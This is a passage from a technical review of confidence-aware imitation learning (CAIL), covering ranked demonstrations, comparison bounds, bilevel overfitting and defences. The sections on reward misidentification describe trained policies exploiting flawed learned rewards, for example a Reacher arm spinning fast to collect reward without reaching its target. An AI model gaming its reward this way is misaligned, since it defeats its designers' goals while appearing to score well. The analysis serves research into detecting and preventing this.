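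The predicted differences are several times the spread between runs, so ten runs of each control would be plenty. CAIL takes 21 minutes per run in Reacher, so all 40 runs would take about 14 hours on one processor.

Two more experiments would show how far the result extends. One would repeat the 1% test with many different pairs and record which policies they came from. The other would repeat the whole test in Ant, where extra labels could help more because CAIL finished almost 1,000 points below the optimal demonstrations.

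### How rankings narrow the set of rewards

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the paper that introduced D-REX, analysed how much a ranking reveals about a reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. The return of a trajectory is then $w\cdot\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the discounted sum of its features. If trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$, the true $w$ has to satisfy

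$$w\cdot(\Phi_j-\Phi_i) > 0.$$

This condition cuts the space of possible $w$ in two and rules out one side.

They use a small example to show why the reward is more ambiguous when it is learned from demonstrations alone. Three actions lead to three different states, and the expert always takes the best action. A reward of 1 for the best state and 0 for the other two explains the expert perfectly, even if one of those two is much worse. If the best state became unreachable, a learner with this reward could not tell which of the remaining two to choose. Ranking one run to each state would show which is better.

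They then derive that

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

random comparisons are enough to rule out $x$% of the wrong rewards. One comparison removes half, and seven remove more than 99%. On this formula, CAIL's ten ranked trajectories look generous.

The derivation assumes that each new comparison rules out half of the remaining candidates. This is too optimistic, because the remaining candidates increasingly resemble the true reward, so fewer comparisons can distinguish them from it. With two features, the fraction left can be calculated exactly. If comparisons point in uniformly random directions, a candidate $w$ at an angle $\theta$ from the true one remains after a comparison with probability $1-\theta/\pi$. Averaged over all angles, a fraction $1/(k+1)$ remains after $k$ comparisons. Ten comparisons therefore leave 9% of the candidates, compared with 0.1% under the halving assumption.

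With many features, each early comparison halves the set, but the set's size is then a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose the reward has 10,000 features, about as many as CAIL's discriminator has parameters. After 45 independent random comparisons, the set is 35 trillion times smaller, yet a typical surviving $w$ is still at about 89.8° to the true one, where 90° means the two are unrelated.

Ten ranked trajectories also supply fewer than 45 independent comparisons, because the nine between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 36. So if CAIL works because of the ranking, the inner loss must already have narrowed the choice of confidence weights to a few directions.

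### Bounds on the number of comparisons

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers comparisons that, unlike CAIL's rankings, also give the degree of preference. If the reward is linear in $p$ features, about $p+1$ well-chosen comparisons of this kind are enough in principle. According to the paper, significantly more would probably be needed in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which comparisons to choose.

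Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a bound for more general scoring functions, including neural networks. They fit the scores with the same kind of likelihood as T-REX and measure how often the learned scores put a new pair in the right order. The bound depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference in score between two items. When it is wider, the learned scores can have larger errors and still order the pair correctly. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the score differences between all the items that matter. If nobody compares items from one group with items from another, the data don't determine the gap between the two groups' scores.

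For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix built from the feature differences between compared items. The differences among ten trajectories span at most nine directions, so with ten or more features the connectivity is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. With two ranked trajectories, this happens with as few as two features. The theorem doesn't cover CAIL, which also learns from imitation, but it confirms that the rankings alone are not enough to learn a reward of this size.

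The bound on the number of trajectory comparisons in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the largest possible return. If annotators follow T-REX's probability model and one run is better by 10, they choose it 99.995% of the time, and almost the same percentage if it is better by 12. Their choices therefore show which run is better but give little information about the size of the gap. The paper addresses this by having people compare single actions in the same state. CAIL's ranking loss uses only the order, so this problem matters less for CAIL.

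Rankings of whole runs can still be informative about single steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a bound for learning from preferences that depends on how well the data cover individual state-action pairs. Most earlier bounds required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is far more demanding. If demonstrators pass 20 forks and turn correctly half the time at each, every correct turn appears in about half of the runs, but only about one run in a million contains all 20. This gives some reason to hope that a method can combine good steps from different people, given enough comparisons.

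### Wrong rankings

Zhang and colleagues tested only error-free rankings, but Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on rankings with mistakes. They started with a correct ranking of nine poor demonstrations in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and randomly swapped neighbouring demonstrations. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs, or roughly five of the 36.

Brown and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare videos of the 12 demonstrations for each Atari game. Six workers judged each pair, and their majority answer was right for 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. With these answers, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games instead of seven. The workers were not players and some may have clicked at random, so Brown and colleagues consider this accuracy a lower bound.

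A comparison that is right 88% of the time carries about 0.47 bits of information, and one that is right 63% of the time carries about 0.05. CAIL would be especially vulnerable to errors if it used a single comparison, because at these error rates 12% to 37% of training runs would start from a reversed ranking. With ten ranked trajectories, one wrong comparison would be mixed in with dozens of correct ones.

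Separate judgements can also contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, CAIL's ranking loss can fall to nearly zero on these three pairs only if all three learned returns are equal. A cycle therefore pushes the learned reward towards rating all three as equally good, so anyone who collects pairwise judgements should resolve cycles before training.

Demonstrations can sometimes be ranked without an annotator. Brown and colleagues ordered them by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later runs are better. In most of their locomotion tests, T-REX did about as well with this order as with the true one, but in the harder Ant test the distance the agent travelled fell from 7.3 with the true order to 1.3. CAIL's demonstrations in Reacher and Ant came from agents saved during training, so they could have been ranked the same way.

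### Comparisons that only separate experts from novices

Annotators may be able to tell an expert from a novice but not one novice from another. Cai and colleagues built COMPILER for this case. An annotator sees random pairs of demonstrations and puts the better one of each pair in one pile and the worse one in another, guessing when both come from experts or both from novices.

At the fork, where a fifth of the demonstrations come from the expert, 32% of random pairs contain one of each kind. The better pile ends up 36% expert and the worse pile 4%. Three times the better pile minus twice the worse pile contains $3\times0.36-2\times0.04 = 1$ part expert and $3\times0.64-2\times0.96 = 0$ parts novice. In general, if $\alpha$ is the expert share and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of the two piles, the expert's distribution is

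$$p_E = \frac{1+\alpha}{2\alpha}\,p_+ - \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\,p_-.$$

With enough pairs, the expert's behaviour can be recovered exactly from these vague answers, but not from CAIL's outer loss, even with a perfect ranking. To avoid training on a negative term, COMPILER mixes the policy's pairs with the worse pile and trains the policy until the mixture matches the better pile. A second version, COMPILER-E, estimates $\alpha$ from the two piles.

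Cai and colleagues compared both versions with CAIL on four simulated tasks. Each task had 100 demonstrations, and CAIL received labels for 5% of them. The table shows the mean returns of CAIL and COMPILER.

| Task | CAIL, 10% expert | COMPILER, 10% expert | CAIL, 50% expert | COMPILER, 50% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 729 | 923 | 1,024 | 1,176 |
| Hopper | 1,663 | 2,968 | 3,613 | 3,369 |
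| Swimmer | 50 | 99 | 102 | 100 |
| Walker2d | 2,024 | 3,343 | 3,164 | 3,669 |

CAIL did well when half of the demonstrations were expert and poorly when a tenth were. Cai and colleagues suggest that the labelled trajectories may all be poor when experts are rare. This is plausible, because if CAIL's five labelled trajectories were drawn at random, the chance that none was expert would be 58% at a 10% share and 3% at a 50% share. The result is the best evidence that CAIL depends on which trajectories are ranked, but it is hard to reconcile with the Reacher test, where two trajectories did as well as 200. The labels may not be the only cause, since the weights also have to move further when experts are rare.

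The comparison doesn't show that COMPILER needs less labelling. Its two piles held 100 demonstrations each, equivalent to 100 vague answers, whereas five ranked trajectories give ten comparisons. COMPILER also used the true expert share, although COMPILER-E did about as well without it on most tasks. In a robustness test, errors of up to five percentage points in the assumed expert share reduced COMPILER's return by at most 4%. That test did not include annotators who mistake a novice for an expert.

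CAIL could also use vague answers by leaving out the pairs that the annotator can't rank. If the annotator can tell only which two of ten trajectories are expert, 16 of the 45 pairs remain, and the information falls from 21.8 bits to 5.5.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tries to do without an annotator by inferring the demonstrators' levels of expertise from a mixed collection of demonstrations. It presents not needing large amounts of ranking feedback as an advantage over T-REX, though T-REX's 66 comparisons per Atari game are not many.

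### Choosing the trajectories to rank

A small ranked set chosen at random can leave out some policies entirely. If five policies contribute 40 demonstrations each, ten demonstrations chosen at random would include none from the best policy about 10% of the time, and would miss at least one of the five policies about 46% of the time. Knowing which policy produced each demonstration would make it easy to take two from each.

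Pairs that differ widely in quality are easier to judge, and the bound by Pukdee and colleagues also improves with wider margins. But comparing only the best items with the worst gives little information about the items in between. In experiments with 16 made-up items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the losing items from very easy to very hard to beat. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. Raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

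Reward models trained on 10,000 preference pairs about text from each of four datasets showed a similar pattern. Training on a dataset with wide margins but poor connectivity to the test data gave 74.0% accuracy, while a dataset with narrower margins and much better connectivity gave 78.4%. The best result, 82.2%, came from a dataset with both wide margins and good connectivity. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) extends this analysis to pairs that include the best of several samples. Selecting samples this way affects both margin and connectivity, and for two of the selection schemes the paper studies, the learner's target reward preserves the true order.

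This suggests that CAIL's ranked set should span the full range of quality and include every common kind of behaviour. The runs should also start from similar conditions. In Reacher, an arm that starts close to its target loses fewer points than one that starts farther away, so a ranking by return partly reflects luck, and CAIL would shift weight towards whatever the lucky runs had in common.

Because CAIL's loss has zero margin, a label changes the weights only if it contradicts the learned order, which is another reason to choose pairs carefully. One could train plain AIRL first, sort the demonstrations by their learned returns and ask the annotator about pairs where that order looks doubtful. At the fork, AIRL wrongly gives right turns the higher learned return, so asking about one left turn and one right turn would reveal the error, while asking about two right turns would not.

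## Lowering the outer loss without better imitation

Choosing the ranked trajectories well only helps if a lower outer loss comes with better imitation, but the loss can fall while the policy stays the same or gets worse. No published experiment on CAIL appears to show this. However, Zhang and colleagues report returns and not the outer loss, so their results could not show it. The evidence that it can happen comes from related methods and from CAIL's equations.

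### What each part of CAIL optimises

Only the confidence weights follow the gradient of the outer loss. The discriminator and the policy train on the inner loss alone.

The policy can get a high learned reward while failing the task, but it can't exploit the outer loss in the same way, because that loss is computed only on stored runs. The confidence weights can lower the outer loss without reflecting the quality of the demonstrations, because gradient descent moves them in whatever direction reduces it.

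The outer loss can fall before the weights have changed. Suppose half of the demonstrated steps show a robot crouching and half show it upright, and the upright runs are better. For a fixed policy, the ideal learned reward in a state includes the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrators' visit frequency to the policy's. With an untrained policy that crouches 90% of the time, this term is $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ for a crouching step and $\log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$ for an upright one. If this term outweighs the rest of the reward, the upright runs rank first and the outer loss is zero even though the weights are still equal. Once the policy divides its time evenly, the term is zero and the ranking depends only on the actions. An outer loss of zero early in training is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the weights. This follows from the equations, but nobody seems to have measured it.

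### Flattening the reward

Shrinking the learned reward lowers the ranking loss without correcting any pair, as the earlier worked example showed. This is harmless for one misordered pair, because the change that shrinks the gap also moves the pair towards the right order, but it becomes a problem when comparisons conflict.

Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs at the fork, each with one left turn and one right turn, and gets one wrong. Let $g$ be the learned reward for left minus the learned reward for right. If $g$ is negative, each of the 99 correct labels adds $|g|$ to the loss. If $g$ is positive, the wrong label adds $g$. The loss is therefore lowest where $g$ is practically zero. Weights of 2.5 on each left turn and 0.625 on each right turn make the two learned rewards practically equal, and the trained robot then turns left half the time and earns 5 out of a possible 10. T-REX's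 likelihood loss is lowest where the robot turns left in 99% of runs, matching the share of labels that favour left, which earns 9.9.

Conflicts can also arise without mistakes. A clumsy run from an easy starting state can earn more reward than a skilled run from a hard one. The true reward reproduces that order, but CAIL's learned reward may not be able to, because at convergence it measures how typical an action is of the weighted demonstrators.

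This problem has been derived mathematically, not observed in experiments. The inner loss also limits the damage, because the weights can flatten the learned reward only by making the demonstrated actions equally common. The policy then becomes more random but still chooses among demonstrated actions.

### More weights than comparisons

A reward that is a weighted sum of nine or more features can generally rank ten runs in any of their 3,628,800 possible orders, including one drawn at random. CAIL's discriminator has more than 10,000 parameters, and in Reacher 10,000 confidence weights influence its training, so a perfect fit to ten ranked runs is weak evidence that the confidence weights reflect demonstration quality.

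The weights may depend on a feature that merely accompanies quality in the ranked runs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains mistakenly learned goals with the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies on the right, so agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Ranking runs of this game would not separate the two goals, because the runs that get the coin also go right.

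Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, list example reweighting among the problems where many solutions fit equally well at both the inner and the outer level. They used a small regression problem to study which of these solutions an optimizer reaches. The outer variables were the heights of 13 artificial data points, chosen so that a model fitted to them would pass through one real point. Many choices of heights achieve this. Optimizing with the exact hypergradient found the smallest heights, while cruder approximations of it found larger ones because they mostly ignored the directions in which the inner model learns slowly.

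CAIL's single trial step is a very crude approximation, so its weights may drift further from equality than the ranking requires. However, the experiment used a linear model and restarted it for every outer step, and CAIL does neither. CAIL's outer gradient also vanishes once every ranked pair is in order, which limits the drift. Outer-level overfitting has been shown in a related setting, but its size in CAIL is unknown.

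Fitting the target closely can also be the goal. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a study of learned data weights for reward models, lists adapting the training data to a specialised target as a benefit of weighting. This helps only if the target represents the task, and ten ranked runs may not represent it.

### What the discriminator remembers

CAIL never restarts its networks when the weights change. Vicol and colleagues call this a warm start and showed that it lets information from the outer objective pass into the inner model.

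One experiment tested whether 10,000 images of handwritten digits could be compressed into a single artificial image with an adjustable label. A linear classifier was trained only on the artificial image, and the outer loss was computed on the real ones. A second version of the experiment used ten artificial images.

| How the classifier trained | Accuracy, one image | Accuracy, ten images |
|---|---|---|
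| Restarted for every outer step | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Continuously, alongside the images | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| From scratch, on the final images of the continuous run | 12.9% | 17.1% |

The final artificial image was nearly useless, yet the classifier trained alongside it recognised nine digits in ten. The image's label had kept shifting during training, so the classifier saw different digits at different times and retained what it had learned about each. The effect also appeared when the outer variables were the settings of a small network that altered the training images. Accuracy on the digits was 92.8% with continuous training and 9.2% after retraining, while guessing would give about 10%.

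If the same thing happens in CAIL, the policy's quality depends on the whole history of the weights, and training with only the final weights might not reproduce it. A low outer loss might also reflect what the discriminator learned under earlier weights. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) guards against leakage by keeping the language model fixed while the weighting model updates, and CAIL does much the same by discarding its trial step. This may not prevent leakage, because the digit classifier never trained on the real images either, yet it learned their content through the artificial ones.

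The leak is less worrying in CAIL because the order of ten runs contains at most 21.8 bits of information, far less than 10,000 labelled images, and because the discriminator keeps training on all 200 demonstrations, which should overwrite some of what it retained. Retraining does not always hurt, either. Vicol and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Luketina and colleagues in which a model retrained from scratch did better than the one trained alongside its settings. According to *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023), relatively few studies have examined how such choices affect the final solution in that neighbouring field.

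### Ranked runs in the training data

The ranked runs are part of the demonstrations, so their steps have weights too. A step in a ranked run is more similar to itself than almost any other step is, so its own weight is usually one of the most effective to adjust for lowering the outer loss.

In the extreme case, the discriminator memorises the demonstrations, and the learned reward of each recorded step depends only on that step's weight. Ten ranked Ant runs with weights from 1.009 for the best down to 1.000 for the worst would then be ordered correctly, and the outer loss would be zero. The other 190 demonstrations would keep equal weights. If two of the ranked runs came from each of the five Ant policies whose returns were given earlier, the return of the imitated mixture would rise by about 0.2 points, from 2,876.

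A real network generalises between similar steps, so this is a limiting case that nobody has reported. Comparing the weights of ranked runs with those of unranked runs from the same policy would show how close CAIL comes to it, but Zhang and colleagues average the two. Ranked runs make up about one run in 20, so they alone could produce a difference of 0.5 between two policies' average weights only if their own average weights differed by 10.

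### Runs of different lengths

As an earlier section explained, a learned reward with no information about walking can still rank Ant's runs correctly by length if it is positive, but it ranks the falls first if it is negative. In CAIL the sign depends on an irrelevant factor, the amount of noise in the demonstrators' actions. At convergence the learned reward is the logarithm of the probability density of the demonstrated action, which is positive when the density exceeds 1. If the actions vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of Ant's eight joints, the learned reward averages $+7.1$ per step. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it averages $-5.8$. In the first case a run that lasts 1,000 steps outranks almost any run that ends in an early fall, and these pairs stop influencing the weights. In the second, the falls rank first, and the ranking loss pushes the weights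 to correct an error caused by the noise in the actions.

This problem has also only been derived, and the original Ant demonstrations probably avoided it by all lasting 1,000 steps. The robot-arm tasks are more exposed to it. According to the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, an arm run can last up to 2,000 steps, and both a success and an accident end it early. The 200 demonstrations contain 200,000 steps, so the average run lasted 1,000 steps, half the limit. A reward of $-1$ per step would correctly rank a 600-step success above a 1,200-step detour, and both above a run that never arrives. It would also rank a collision after 300 steps above all three. With this reward, the outer loss would be zero if the ranked set contained no collisions.

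### High rewards where nobody ranked anything

The policy can exploit the learned reward by moving into states where the reward is wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this for rewards fitted directly to comparisons, as in T-REX. The paper uses "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward does well on held-out comparisons but produces a poor policy.

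For Reacher, one of their tasks, they ranked simulated runs by true return, fitted a reward to all pairs of these runs, and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between other runs. They then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its true return. A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.6 and reached the target in 82.7% of runs.

| Training comparisons | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | True return | Success rate |
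|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |

With the most data, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Under the learned reward, this behaviour scored a total of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy that reached the target, so the failure came from the reward, not the reinforcement learning. The same problem occurred in two tasks with an assistive robot. When the robot had to scratch an itch, the learned reward predicted 92.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy succeeded in 1.3% of runs.

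The spinning came from a slight correlation between joint speed and reward in the training runs. Suppose a learned reward adds 0.01 per unit of joint speed. In ranked runs with speeds up to 5, this adds at most 0.05 per step, which hardly affects the ranking. A policy that spins at a speed of 200 collects 2 per step, or 100 over a 50-step run. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the Reacher policy. This did not help in a feeding task, where the reward model's error involved a relevant input. The model rewarded moving the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head, because nearly all the training runs approached from the front.

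CAIL has a protection that T-REX lacks, because its discriminator keeps training on the policy's own pairs. When the policy starts to spin at an unusual speed, the reward for doing so falls, so exploitation should be temporary. The protection is weaker where some demonstrators did the same thing. The poor agents in CAIL's Reacher collection also spun around the centre, so spinning appears in both the demonstrations and the policy's pairs, and only low weights on those demonstrations can keep its reward low. The protection also ends when training does, so someone who kept the learned reward and trained a new policy on it would be in the same position as Tien and colleagues.

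They tried to add a similar protection by penalising the policy for moving away from the states in the reward model's training data, using a discriminator to measure the distance. The policy exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse.

Misidentification could also partly explain why T-REX's returns varied widely in CAIL's Reacher test, even with all 200 runs ranked. The policy may have exploited a flaw in the reward in some training runs but not in others.

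### When a correct ranking selects the wrong data

The outer loss assumes that better demonstrations make better training data. Agia and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with demonstrations labeled for quality. They compared their method, CUPID, with DemInf, which scores demonstrations without running the policy. DemInf selected the demonstrations labeled highest in quality, but policies trained on CUPID's selection matched or beat those trained on DemInf's.

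The CUPID experiments also included policies trained on data chosen directly by the quality labels, as an approximate upper bound. A version of CUPID that adds a quality score to its estimate of each demonstration's effect on success beat this bound in three of five comparisons. So a learner can rank demonstrations correctly by quality and still not get the best training set. These policies were trained by behaviour cloning. Quality should predict usefulness better in CAIL, because an adversarial learner that matched its weighted data exactly would get the average return of that data. But a learner with limited data can also benefit from the variety in mediocre demonstrations.

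### Evidence that the signal works

CAIL's published results suggest that none of these problems was severe in the tasks it was tested on. The average weights of the five demonstrating policies rose with their returns, which would not have happened if the ranking loss had mostly fitted chance patterns. The final policies also had the highest mean true return in all four tasks, even though the learner never sees that return.

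In Reacher, ranking all 200 runs instead of two did not improve the policy, as it should have if the weights had overfitted the two ranked runs. Either the weights did not overfit, or they had little effect on the result.

An outside signal is probably better than none. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested two methods that derive weights from the learner's own state. BCND weights each demonstrated action by its probability under the current policy, which favours whatever behaviour is most common. It did better than plain behaviour cloning when half of the demonstrations were optimal, but worse when fewer than a quarter were. WGAIL, which also uses the discriminator, was the best method at one half but dropped to about GAIL's level below a quarter. CAIL continued to perform well in Reacher when Zhang and colleagues varied the share of optimal demonstrations, though they didn't test BCND or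 WGAIL.

Misidentification doesn't always happen, either. Tien and colleagues found that a reward fitted to 7,140 comparisons was roughly right in HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Ant also rewards forward speed, so it may be one of the easier cases.

One weakness of the returns as evidence is that Zhang and colleagues could see the true return when they tested learning rates. A user without a reward function would have to choose the learning rates by some other measure. The outer loss is the obvious candidate, but it would be zero for many settings and so could not rank those settings.

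### Defences

**Held-out rankings.** Removing the ranked runs from the inner training set prevents the outer loss from being lowered directly through those runs' own weights. It gives up 5% of the demonstrations, a small enough loss to make this the default. A second ranked set, never used in the weight updates, would test for overfitting. Five extra runs make a reasonable test, because a reward that orders runs at random ranks five correctly one time in 120, compared with one time in six for three runs.

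Held-out rankings of stored runs don't reveal misidentification, though. Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward scored 96.6% on such a test. When they added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

A likelihood loss tolerates the occasional wrong label, as in the example with 100 pairs. A margin would keep the loss from reaching zero at a tie, but a learner can satisfy any margin by scaling up all the rewards. Dividing each gap between returns by the standard deviation of the learned returns removes the effect of scale. For example, if the true order of three runs is A, B, C, learned returns of 5, 6 and 1 give a loss of 0.46, and so do returns of 0.005, 0.006 and 0.001. The denominator needs a small constant to avoid division by zero when all the returns are equal.

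Neither change corrects for run length. Comparing segments of equal length would correct for it, if the annotator can rank segments. Averaging the reward over the run is simpler, but it discards useful information in tasks such as the robot arm, where a quick success is better than a slow one.

**Coarser weights.** With one weight per demonstrator, CAIL would have only five numbers to fit to the ranking, and they could not single out the ranked runs. A small network that computes the weights, such as Meta-Weight-Net, is a compromise that still allows different weights within a run. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tunes Meta-Weight-Net on only ten images per class. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) trains a network that can also score examples outside the training set. With such a network in CAIL,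 one could learn the weighting from half of the demonstrations and check whether it favours the better ones in the other half. A shared network can still learn an accidental feature, and it would then apply the mistake to all the demonstrations.

A cap on each weight would also help. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues keep their weights between 0 and 1. CAIL limits weights only through rescaling, which would allow a single step in Reacher to have a weight of 10,000.

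Training a new AIRL learner from scratch with the final confidence weights frozen shows whether the weights or the history of training produced the result. In Reacher this should take no longer than CAIL's 21 minutes. This test matters most to anyone who wants to reuse the weights, for instance to clean a dataset for another learner. Zhang and colleagues don't report running it.

**Ranking the policy's own runs** is the only kind of ranking that covers the states the policy visits. It would expose a spinning arm immediately, because an annotator would put that run last despite its high learned return. Tien and colleagues likewise suggest collecting comparisons repeatedly during training. The labour is modest, since inserting five new runs into an existing order of ten takes at most four comparisons each, or 20 in total, and one could repeat this a few times during training. The stored ranking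 would grow with each round, and the discriminator would have to give sensible rewards to the policy's behaviour as well as the demonstrators'.

Counting how often the policy completes the task measures true outcomes without relying on the learned reward or the ranking. With 25 runs, the number Agia and colleagues used on their real robot, a measured success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a policy that spins instead of reaching, but not to choose between similar settings. Repeatedly choosing settings by their measured success rate can also overfit that measure, as with any other outer loss. If 20 settings all had a true success rate of 60% and each got 25 runs, the best of them would appear to succeed about 78% of the time. The reported success rate should therefore come from a new set of runs with the chosen policy.
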